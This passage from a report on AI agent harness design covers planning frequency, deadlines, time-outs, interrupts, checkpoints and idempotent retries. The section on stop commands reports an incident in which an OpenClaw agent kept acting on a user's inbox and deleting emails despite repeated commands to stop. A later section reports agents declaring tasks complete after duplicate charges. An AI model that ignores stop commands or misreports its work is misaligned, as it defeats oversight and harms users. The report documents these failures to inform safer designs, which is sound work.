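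A third experiment, by the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *Efficient Agents*, used GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web searches and other tools. The table compares the three:

| Experiment | Least frequent planning | In between | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues, reward in Crafter | 0.343 (never) | 0.379 (every 4 steps) | 0.349 |
| Lu and colleagues, success in BabyAI | 53.3% (every 5 steps) | 62.6% (every 2 steps) | 68.2% |
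| *Efficient Agents*, accuracy on GAIA | 53.3% (every 4 steps) | 57.6% (every 2 steps) | 53.3% |

The GAIA result is weak evidence for an intermediate frequency, because the gap is only seven questions out of 165 and could easily be due to chance.

The BabyAI result is larger, but its cause is less clear than Lu and colleagues suggest. They trained the model with a fresh plan at every step, so it had no practice at following an older one. The 68.2% also matches the model's score in the main results, which combines task completion with route efficiency. If the other two figures use the same measure, part of the drop comes from longer routes rather than failed tasks.

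Paglieri and colleagues describe the intermediate peak as consistent across models, but their additional tests are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network game when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. It did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tags for plans with those for its reasoning. Some of the apparent instability may therefore be a formatting problem.

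No single interval between plans is likely to suit every agent. Detailed plans go out of date sooner than general ones, as do plans for a game with monsters compared with plans for a database. The best interval also depends on how good the model's plans are and what it was trained to do.

One solution is to let the agent decide when to plan. Prompting alone was not enough, because models that Paglieri and colleagues told to plan only when necessary often planned either always or never. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate games in which a larger model planned at varying intervals, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. The small model reached a reward of 0.387, slightly above the best score of the 70-billion-parameter model, with 85% fewer output tokens. Without the imitation stage, the same reinforcement learning produced an agent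 that scored 0.210 when it could plan and 0.274 when it could not. This suggests that a weak model can lack the skill to plan well and may perform better if it does not plan.

In all three experiments, the agent still chose each action after seeing the latest result and kept the plan in its context only as advice. The results therefore show how often to rewrite the plan, but not what happens when an agent commits to a list of calls and lets the harness run it.

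### Full plans revised only on failure

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two ways of planning on 3,044 questions that require several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One version of the agent made a single call, read the result and chose the next. The other committed to a complete plan, and the model saw the results only if a call failed or returned nothing useful, in which case it wrote a new plan for the remaining steps. Each of four models answered every question three times with each version.

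Accuracy with full plans and with step-by-step planning differed by less than 3 percentage points in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Among the larger gaps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans on two of the database sets, while Qwen3, an open model, scored 10 points higher step by step on the Wikipedia questions.

Full plans usually needed a third to a half as many tokens as step-by-step planning. A step-by-step agent rereads the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history before every call, so the saving was greatest on the dataset with the most tools. The saving in money may be smaller, because three of the four models wrote more tokens when they made full plans, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. Many providers also discount input the model has recently processed.

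Otani and colleagues made failed calls more common by demanding exact database terms or returning only the top search result. Neither step-by-step nor full planning had a consistent advantage, although the step-by-step agents might have been expected to recover better because they saw every result. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse step by step because it got stuck repeating calls. With only the top search result available, it repeated an identical call on 67% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 14% when it made full plans. On one question, it kept searching step by step for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger. With a full plan, it moved on to the other director in the question and later returned to Schlesinger with a more specific search. The researchers suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan makes a model reconsider its approach, while choosing only the next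 call makes it easy to try the same thing again.

These loops may be less common in products. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had both versions write tool calls as plain structured text, because the models' built-in tool-call format doesn't support complete plans. Developers train models on the built-in format, so not using it may have put the step-by-step agents at a disadvantage.

The study also found that, for agents with full plans, an increase of one standard deviation in chain depth reduced the odds of a correct answer by 15% to 50%, depending on the model and dataset. Planning step by step did not reduce this effect in any of the 12 comparisons, and increased it in two. This fits the compounding formula, which depends on the number of steps but not on the planning horizon.

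Databases are orderly, so a model can often guess in advance which lookups it will need, but websites are harder to predict. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and its opening hours. A model wrote a list of subgoals, then chose clicks and searches to reach each one. If it repeatedly failed to reach a subgoal, it reviewed what it had tried and could revise the plan once, either continuing from the last success or starting again.

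This one revision substantially raised both the share of subgoals reached and the share of tasks completed for GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. GPT-5 nano's new plans looked less like human-written plans, but the agent was better able to carry them out on the actual site. This is good evidence that plans made before seeing a site rest partly on guesses. However, the revision also gave the agent more time on the task, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better plan.

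Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of tasks. In one task, the agent correctly tried to select a theme park from a menu, but it failed three times and reopened the menu between attempts. Changing the planning horizon would not have helped with that menu. About a third of all the agent's actions left the page unchanged. GPT-5 nano was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so stronger models probably do better.

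Given Otani and colleagues' results, full plans are a reasonable default for predictable lookups. They are riskier for actions that change something outside the agent, because the agents in that study returned to the model only when a call failed. If the travel agent's search finds a window seat at five times the usual fare, the call has succeeded, so the harness goes on to book the seat and cancel the old flight. The plan would need a condition, such as a maximum fare, that sends the decision back to the model. Aghzal and colleagues tried a broader check, in which a model judged whether each subgoal had been reached. They reviewed 50 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 41.

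Every task in the database study also involved only reading, so a bad plan could produce a wrong answer but nothing worse. For a task like the rebooking, a sensible compromise is to plan the order of the steps in advance and have the model look at the results again before any irreversible step. The model then works from a full list of steps, with the cancellation at the end, but doesn't cancel based on a guess about what the search will find.

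### How long deployed agents run before a person looks

The argument from supervision is that a person can catch mistakes sooner when the agent works in shorter stretches between reviews. If an agent makes a mistake at a random point in a stretch of 10 steps, it takes another 4.5 steps on average before the person looks. In a stretch of 50, it takes another 24.5. A longer stretch also gives the person more to read and more work to undo.

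Most deployed agents in 2025 ran for short stretches. In an online survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. These percentages are based on 60 of the survey's 306 valid responses, 86 of which were about systems in production or pilot use. Pan and colleagues advertised the survey through conferences, an online course and professional networks.

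With 60 answers, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample, which they were not. A "step" is also loosely defined. In the insurance system that always checks coverage first, the model chooses how to complete each stage, so one stage can involve several tool calls. The figure also doesn't measure how far ahead agents plan, since an agent that runs for ten steps may have planned all ten or only the next one.

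The teams in the interviews limited the number of steps because the problems were hard, more steps meant more delay, and a model can plan the same task differently each time. They also relied on people because many results were difficult to check automatically. A coding agent can compile its program and run tests within minutes, but an agent handling insurance may learn of a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late. The one team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox and tested every change before it reached the live system.

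### What more capable models change

The survey closed in October 2025, and models have become much more capable since. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress using the 50% time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is separate from the planning horizon, since an agent can complete a day-long task while choosing one call at a time.

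Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly after the survey closed, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to an AXRP podcast interview with METR's David Rein (2026). By then METR was running short of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks it used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. METR has since reported that models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

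Claude Opus 4.5 failed half the time on tasks nearly five hours long, so it could not be relied on to work that long without supervision. If failures occur at a constant rate, as in the compounding formula, it had a 90% chance of success on a task of about 44 minutes and a 98% chance on one of about eight minutes. A model with twice the time horizon could work for twice as long at each level of reliability. Real failures probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that Opus 4.5 could work reliably for much less than five hours.

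METR's measurements also focus on software engineering, where an agent can often run tests that make its errors easier to find and repair. Better models weaken the argument from compounding errors most where tests or other quick checks exist. The insurance agent gains less from better models because it may still see no sign of a mistake until weeks later.

Even in 2025, delay was a weak reason to keep an agent's runs short. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had systems that could work in the background, and two-thirds of survey respondents could accept a wait of minutes or more. Unpredictable planning may be a more persistent reason. Some teams kept older models because a newer one broke a workflow that they had built around the old model's behavior, so a more capable model doesn't immediately lead to longer runs.

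Stale plans will remain a problem however good models become, because no model can predict that another passenger is about to take the last seat. But an agent can remedy this without a person's help by reading the latest results before it acts.

Supervision is the most durable of the three reasons, but it doesn't support a fixed limit of ten steps. The travel agent can cancel the flight on its first or second call, and a person who checks only after the tenth is too late to stop it. An agent that compares fares for 200 steps changes nothing, so a person can safely wait until the end to check. As models become more reliable, it makes more sense to bring in a person just before steps the agent can't undo, rather than after a set number of steps.

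## Deadlines, time-outs and budgets

An agent running unattended needs something to end the run if a tool hangs or the work goes on too long. A time-out is the longest the harness waits for one call. A deadline is the time by which the whole task must end. A budget caps the steps, tool calls, tokens or money that a run may use.

Developers often combine them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how well models write engineering simulations, every attempt had two hours and 2 million tokens, and each agent had 200 steps. Some of the harnesses added limits such as 120 seconds per script or $75 in total cost. Each kind of limit catches a different failure:

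| Limit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out on one call | A tool or model that never answers | Many slow calls that each finish just in time |
| Deadline for the task | A slow run, whatever the cause | Heavy spending in a short time, for example by many subagents at once |
| Cap on steps or tool calls | An agent that repeats a quick, cheap call | A single call that hangs |
| Cap on tokens | Long reasoning and a history that keeps growing | Slow tools |
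| Cap on money | Heavy use of expensive models | A run that costs little but keeps the user waiting |

A cap on the cost of a run usually covers what the developer pays for the model. It does not stop the travel agent from buying a $900 ticket. Preventing that requires a permission rule or a requirement that a person approve the purchase.

Deadlines, time-outs and budgets are often off unless the developer sets them. In gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, a call has no deadline by default and can wait more or less forever, according to the documentation page *Deadlines*. Docker's *Budget* describes separate caps on money, tokens and working time for the company's agent software, whose runs are also unlimited by default.

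### Why a token limit does not bound the wait

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the duration of a run with N steps as a sum:

total time = Σ generation time + Σ tool time

Each sum runs over steps 1 to N. A token limit affects only the generation time. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens per step at 50 tokens a second. Ten steps use 1,000 tokens and take 20 seconds to generate. If each step's tool call takes 1 second, the run lasts 30 seconds. If each takes 50 seconds, the run lasts 8 minutes and 40 seconds but uses the same number of tokens.

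The time needed to generate a given number of tokens also varies, because a busy server writes each answer more slowly. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a small open model on one graphics processor. The model wrote a long answer at about 36 tokens a second when handling 8 simultaneous requests, and at about 17 when handling 56. At those speeds, 1,000 tokens take about 28 and 57 seconds respectively.

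Time-outs don't bound the wait very tightly either. Suppose a task needs eight tool calls in sequence, each with a 30-second time-out and two retries. Each call can then use three attempts of 30 seconds:

8 calls × 3 attempts × 30 seconds = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes

That is only the time spent on tools, excluding generation and pauses between attempts. If each call succeeds on its third attempt, just before the time-out, the harness records eight successful calls after the customer has waited 12 minutes.

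Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, three layers each retry three times, making four attempts each, so one click by a user can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on a database. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* therefore recommends retrying at a single layer in most cases. A deadline should also cover all the attempts together. Newton-King explains in *Reliable gRPC services with deadlines and cancellation* that in Microsoft's version of gRPC, a call that reaches its deadline skips any remaining retries.

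### Keeping a two-minute promise

To finish on time, the harness can work out a fresh time-out before every attempt:

time-out = the smaller of the usual time-out and (time left − reserve)

The reserve is time the harness keeps back for a closing report. Suppose the travel application promises an answer within two minutes and reserves 15 seconds. If the airline's seat search hangs, the run goes like this:

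| Time | Event | Left for work |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The customer sends the request | 105 s |
| 0:10 | The agent has found the booking and starts a seat search with a 30-second time-out | 95 s |
| 0:40 | The search times out and the harness retries it | 65 s |
| 1:10 | The search times out again and the harness retries it | 35 s |
| 1:40 | The search times out a third time, with too little time for another | 5 s |

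The harness now asks the model for a closing message and gives it no tools, so it can't start anything new. The customer learns before 2:00 that the search failed and the old booking still stands. The closing message needs a time-out too, with a prewritten message to send if the model takes too long.

*Task-Aware Harness Provisioning* uses this design for agents that help to run infrastructure such as water pumps.

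In the main experiments of *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026), each task had a hard limit of 300 seconds and a soft limit 45 seconds before that. At the soft limit, the agent got one last call, without tools, to answer from the evidence it had.

An application also has to pass its deadline to the software behind each tool. In Google's example, a server with 30 seconds to answer works for 7 seconds and then gives the next server 23. That server works for 4 seconds and passes on 19. If a server uses its own fixed limit instead, the servers below it may keep working on a request the user has abandoned. gRPC passes on the number of seconds left rather than the time of day because the clocks on two machines may differ.

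Subagents need the same treatment. The prompt in *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent framework, tells an agent to raise its own code's time-out to 86,400 seconds (one day) before it calls a subagent, because a shorter limit could cut the subagent off. This prevents the cutoff but leaves almost no limit. Both problems are avoided if the agent passes its remaining time on to the subagent. Parallel subagents can each have all the remaining time, but they have to divide the remaining money.

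A deadline should start when the customer sends the request. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a 2.1-second deadline that began when the data for a decision arrived. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so almost every answer was late regardless of the model's speed.

Some tools report progress during a long call. The Model Context Protocol lets an application restart a call's time-out after each report, but recommends a maximum that reports cannot extend, so that a faulty server cannot keep the call open indefinitely.

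### Why telling the model is not enough

A model produces nothing while it waits for a tool. If the seat search hangs, the model cannot check the time, so only the harness can end the call. The model could in principle track time between calls, but four studies suggest that models do this unreliably.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice that an earlier result may be out of date. They wrote conversations in 76 scenarios, from regulations that rarely change to share prices, and varied the time before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from the earlier result. The score averages a model's success rates on these two kinds of case, so guessing earns 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with timestamps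 on every message. Most models responded to timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not a new call made sense. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect, although detailed examples helped two of the reasoning models.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, gave pairs of agents four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The simulation deducted the time a person would need to speak each message. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also showed the seconds left. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, so the failures were not due to an inability to negotiate.

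Reminding agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, produced even more deals than a countdown did. Part of the countdown's benefit may therefore come from pressure to settle rather than from knowing the time. Telling agents to estimate the time themselves raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. A developer would have to test each model to find out which message works.

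Ma and colleagues gave models three quarters of the time they normally took on a problem, and a timer they could consult. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each finished only 33% of problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, in time, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 always used the timer. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that was zero for late answers. Training raised the share of problems it finished in time from 30% to 53%, but raised its accuracy only from 27% to 33%. The reward was also higher for correct answers that used more of the allowed time, which is a strange incentive if the user would be happy with a quick answer.

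In the newest study, *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested much stronger models. They asked agents to work on each of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task at three requested durations. In separate runs, the agents forecast how long a task would take them.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
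| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss from the requested time | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical miss when forecasting a task | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers swapped the agents' harnesses, so it comes mainly from the models. Afterwards, agents could estimate how long they had worked if the conversation contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, their typical error grew to between 2.6-fold and 5.4-fold.

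The instruction was to work for a "full" period, not to finish by a deadline. A small overrun may even be the better way to follow it, so Astra's late runs, 34% of the total, are not all failures. Fable's overruns on short requests are harder to justify. When asked to work for 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

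Models are getting better at managing time, but an application can't yet rely on this to keep a promise to a customer. Telling the model the limit still helps, because it can then choose steps that use less time or fewer tokens. An application can use both an advisory limit and an enforced one. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit, in which Claude sees a running countdown of tokens and tries to finish before they run out. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced limit, in which Anthropic's platform tracks a session's cost and pauses the run at the cap.

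A time limit has to stop the work itself. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the harness stops any command after 30 minutes, along with every process the command started, and notifies the model. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a script that runs for more than 100 seconds returns an ordinary error, and the model can try a faster one.

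A harness can't easily stop work on someone else's server. An airline, for example, may complete a booking after the harness has stopped waiting, and a retry could then buy a second seat. Amazon warns that an action may have happened even if the request timed out. The harness should check for the booking before retrying, unless the airline's system recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once.

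### How a deadline changes the best amount of reasoning

Many models can answer at once or reason first, and reasoning usually gives better answers if time doesn't matter. Barazandeh and colleagues studied cases where time does matter. In their simulated laboratory, a model reads measurements of a sample and accepts or rejects it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

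A comparison of Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without reasoning covered 600 decisions at each deadline. With a 60-second deadline, reasoning earned 0.123 more points per decision than answering directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, the advantage was only 0.005 points, because 55% of the reasoned answers arrived in time, compared with 99% of the direct ones.

The deadline also removed the most useful answers. In another 1,200 decisions with reasoning available, answers that would have missed the 2.1-second deadline were worth 0.251 points more than rejection, while those that met it were worth 0.051 more. The model had skipped reasoning in 96% of the answers that met the deadline. It presumably spent longer on the hard samples, where a reasoned answer was worth the most.

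A developer who measures quality and speed separately would overestimate the value of reasoning under a deadline. The reasoned answers were worth 0.161 on average and 45% arrived in time, which suggests a value of 0.45 × 0.161, or about 0.073 per decision. But the answers that arrived in time were worth only 0.051 on average, so the actual value was about 0.023. Some of the difference came from mixing easier and harder groups of decisions, but within comparable groups the estimate was still about twice the true value. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that late answers were worth more than timely ones. The two runs disagreed on whether reasoning beats a direct answer at 2.1 seconds, so that remains unsettled.

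The best model changed with the deadline too. In a comparison of four Claude models on a selected set of decisions, Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning earned the most at 2.1 seconds. From 4 seconds onwards, Opus 5.5 with faster, more expensive output did best. Server load can matter as much as the choice of model. Raising the number of simultaneous requests to the small open model from 8 to 56 cut the share of its reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline from 79% to 1%.

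These were single decisions without tools, and an exact calculation would have beaten every model. In a task with tools, slow calls can make reasoning more worthwhile. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text games against the clock, and added a delay to each move. With no delay, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one in one of the games because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds, both could make only a few moves, and the larger model did best in all four games. If the travel agent has time for only two slow searches, spending a few extra seconds to choose them well adds little to the total time.

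### Rushed work and partial results

Deadlines sometimes produce rushed or unfinished work. Ma and colleagues found that time limits made GPT-5.1 reason very briefly and lowered its accuracy. In one AgentTime computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Google warns that a short deadline can make the requests that need the most computation fail every time, even though most requests are fine.

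But extra time often doesn't improve the result. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest requests in AgentTime as on the shortest, and its score improved on only 23% of tasks. Of the 49 longer Astra runs that ended on time and whose records the researchers could classify, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11, was rechecking earlier work in 24, and appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up in 14.

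The deadline should therefore fit the kind of task. For calls between its own services, Amazon chooses an acceptable share of false time-outs, such as 0.1%, and sets the limit at the duration that 99.9% of calls stay within. A developer can similarly set an agent's deadline from the durations of past runs. The agent's own forecast is a poor substitute, because all three models in AgentTime gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median runs took between 6 and 13. Most respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey could accept waits of minutes, so many applications can allow a generous limit.

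When a run reaches its limit, a hard stop ends whatever is running, while a soft stop prevents new work and gives the agent time to return its best result so far. The 300-second harness uses a soft stop first, then a hard stop if the agent doesn't finish. A soft stop suits tasks whose partial results are useful. For example, a customer who asked for a comparison of ten airlines can still use a comparison of six, provided that the agent names the four it didn't check.

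Other tasks have no useful partial result. Half a money transfer or a partly converted database can be worse than no change. If the rebooking stops between the new booking and the cancellation, the customer pays for two seats. Before making the new booking, the harness should check that there is enough time for both steps, and not start if there isn't. Once the first step begins, it should let both finish even if the answer is a few seconds late. A long database conversion can instead save its state at safe points and check the deadline only there.

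## Interrupting and resuming a run

A deadline is one reason to stop a run. A run may also have to pause because an action needs approval, the agent has a question, or the user has changed their mind. These pauses are interrupts, and afterwards the run can resume, change course or end. The harness, the agent or the user can raise one:

| Raised by | The run resumes | The run changes course | The run ends |
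|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | A manager approves a refund | The manager lowers the amount first | The run hits its cost cap and nobody raises it |
| Agent | The customer confirms which booking to change | The customer picks a different flight from those the agent offers | The customer can't supply a missing password |
| User | The customer reads the results so far and lets the agent continue | The customer decides to travel on Thursday instead | The customer presses stop |

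The developer chooses where the harness pauses, and an agent asks its questions between tool calls. A user can interrupt at any moment, even halfway through a payment, so user interrupts are the hardest to handle.

### Saving and restoring a run

If a person answers within seconds, the program can simply wait. If the agent asks on Friday and a manager answers on Monday, the server may have restarted in between, so the harness needs a way to put the run away and bring it back:

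1. Reach a safe point, where no tool call is running and the conversation includes the result of every finished call.
2. Save a checkpoint with the conversation, the pending request and whatever remains of the budget.
3. Release resources such as open connections and the machine the agent was using.
4. Wait for an answer.
5. Reload the checkpoint, possibly on another machine.
6. Resume, and pass the answer to the step that asked for it.

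LangGraph, an agent-building library from the company LangChain, lets developers pause a run and resume it later. The developer divides a program into steps called nodes and calls `interrupt()` where the run should pause. LangGraph then stops the node, saves the run's state under an identifier called a thread ID, and waits indefinitely for an answer. To resume the run, the application sends the answer with the same thread ID, because a new ID would start an empty run.

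Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes paused runs that can wait for months without keeping the agent running, but advises developers to set an expiry. Its examples include a reminder after four hours, a referral to a manager after 24 hours and an expiry after seven days.

A checkpoint saves the state of a run, but outside conditions can change while the run is paused. A seat that the agent found on Friday may be gone by Monday. LangChain therefore tells developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything.

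LangGraph also restarts the whole node instead of continuing from the line where it paused, so any code before the interrupt runs a second time. CloudWeGo's *Eino*, another agent framework, reruns the interrupted node too, and gives it an empty input unless the developer saved the original. Cloudflare restarts code that a model has written, but logs the calls that finished and reuses their results instead of making them again.

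### One pause per tool call or one for a batch

A model can request several tool calls at once, and more than one may need approval. By default, LangChain raises one interrupt for the whole batch, and the reviewer answers with a list of decisions in the same order as the calls. No tool in the batch runs until the reviewer answers, even one that only reads data.

In the alternative mode, each call that needs approval raises its own interrupt. Calls that don't need approval run immediately, and an approved call doesn't have to wait for decisions on the others. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. Batching still helps when actions depend on each other, because a reviewer who sees, for example, a booking and a cancellation together is less likely to approve only the cancellation.

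The reviewer can approve a call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. The last option is for tools that collect an answer from a person, and the model treats the response as a successful result. If a reviewer responds "not this one" to a refund call instead of rejecting it, the agent may treat the refund as completed.

Resuming can also cause tools to run twice. If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their interrupts still appear as pending. Answering those interrupts again runs their tools again.

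When a run resumes, LangGraph also rechecks whether the call needs approval. Suppose a company requires approval only outside office hours. The agent requests a refund at 8 p.m., and a manager rejects it at 9 the next morning. Approval is no longer required at that hour, so the refund runs despite the rejection. To prevent this, the rule has to depend on something that stays the same, such as the refund amount or the time of the original request.

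### A refund that goes out twice

Restarting a node is harmless if the first part only read data. In this simplified example, it paid someone:

```python
def refund_step(booking):
    pay_refund(booking, amount=90)
    answer = interrupt("Refunded $90. Add a $50 voucher?")
    if answer == "yes":
        send_voucher(booking, amount=50)
```

The first time through, the code refunds $90 of a $300 ticket and pauses for the manager. When the manager answers, the node restarts from the beginning and refunds another $90 before it reaches the voucher. A payment service that caps refunds at the original price would not catch this, because $180 is less than $300.

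An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Many payment services let the caller make a payment idempotent by attaching an idempotency key, a label by which the service recognises a repeat:

| Stage | Without a key | With the same key both times |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | The service pays $90 | The service pays $90 and stores the result under the key |
| After the manager answers | The service pays another $90 | The service finds the key and returns the stored result |
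| Total refund | $180 | $90 |

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores the first result for each key, whether the request succeeded or failed. It returns an error if the details of a repeated request differ from the original, so a caller can't accidentally use an old key for a new amount.

The key has to be the same on both passes. If the refund node generates a random key, the restart generates a different one and the customer gets paid twice. The developer can create the key in an earlier node, so that the checkpoint includes it, or build it from a case number. A booking number alone is a poor choice, because the same booking might later qualify for a second, legitimate refund.

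Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may delete them once they are 24 hours old, and then treats a reused key as a new request. If the agent issues the refund on Friday and the manager answers on Monday, the key may no longer prevent a second refund.

LangChain mainly advises putting the refund after the pause or in a separate node, which avoids this problem. Once a separate refund node has finished, the checkpoint records it, and resuming from a later pause doesn't run it again. One developer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* complained that splitting nodes this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". It is worth the trouble for payments, but the refund node still runs again if the harness crashes in the short gap between issuing the refund and saving the checkpoint. A careful application therefore also uses the key, which prevents a second refund in that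 case.

### Making a stop take effect

A stop command works reliably only if it reaches the harness. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was using an OpenClaw agent that she had told to ask for approval before acting on her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when the harness shortened its conversation history, and it kept going despite repeated commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", Yue wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She had to run to the computer and end the agent's processes there.

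The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost. Either way, if the user types a request to stop, the model still has to interpret it. A stop button in the harness can block the next tool call regardless of what the model does. The user needs to be able to reach that button from wherever they are.

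Even a good stop button can't always halt a call that is already running. If the agent was booking a flight, the airline may still complete the booking, as it may after a time-out, so the resumed agent has no record of whether the booking exists. Most research on this uncertainty concerns time-outs.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work through what happens if a check finds no sign of the action. The table shows how many times the action ends up happening:

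| True situation | Retry with the original key | Retry with a different key | Don't retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first request failed | Once | Once | Never |
| The first request is still in progress | Once | Twice | Once |
| The first request succeeded but doesn't show up yet | Once | Twice | Once |

Without a valid key, a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first request failed and can't take effect later, because otherwise a good outcome depends on luck.

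Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents using nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again.

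Li proves that more careful checking can't fully solve this. Suppose the agent always completes the task within time T of the time-out if the first request was lost. To do so, it has to send the request again at some point. Now suppose the first request wasn't lost but takes effect after a delay δ, and a finished action takes a time λ to show up in a check. If

δ > T + λ

the agent sees exactly the same evidence in both cases until it retries. It therefore retries in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

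Waiting before checking works if the delay has a known, short limit. With the 90-second delay, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking and retrying got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%, and runs lasted 50 simulated minutes on average. When every action accepted an idempotency key and the harness attached the keys, 94% of runs were right, and they took 1.5 minutes on average. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from models that changed the key when they retried. A harness that creates each key and keeps it fixed would prevent the duplicates caused by changed keys.

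Some safeguards increased duplicates. Li tried telling the model that the harness would check before any retry. With GPT-6 Sol, the share of runs in which the agent asked a person about a request still in progress fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the agent relied on a check that couldn't detect such requests. Duplicates were also more common when a check was available (28% to 31%) than when none was (13%), because agents without a check usually asked a person. The simulated person always knew the answer, which a real employee might not.

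Weaker models struggle even when they could check whether an action took effect. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models an error that didn't reveal this. The agents mishandled the error in about half of the runs, and 41% of those runs repeated the effect. The simulated app often refused the second attempt, which limited the harm. The best models coped well. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.2% of tasks with the error and 96.6% without it. For such models, the remaining risk therefore comes mostly from requests still in progress, which keys can handle but better reasoning alone can't.

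### Work left half done

A stop can also arrive between two actions that belong together, such as booking a new flight and cancelling the old one. The harness can then carry out the second action, leave it undone, or run a compensating action, which offsets the first. In this example, it would cancel the new booking, perhaps for a fee.

To make this possible, the harness can record a compensating action for each step as it finishes. If several steps need undoing, it should usually run the compensating actions in reverse order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. These actions need the same protection as any others. If the harness repeats one because of an interrupt, the airline might charge the fee twice, and refunding the wrong charge creates a second error.

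Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later compensates with a refund, because the customer still paid twice and may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, so the customer might have had no reason to look for a duplicate.

The harness shouldn't automatically undo the agent's actions whenever someone presses stop. A customer who stops the agent because a hotel looks too expensive may still want the flight. Unless a delay would cost money, the harness can pause, list what the agent has and hasn't done, and let the customer choose.

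### When the user changes the request

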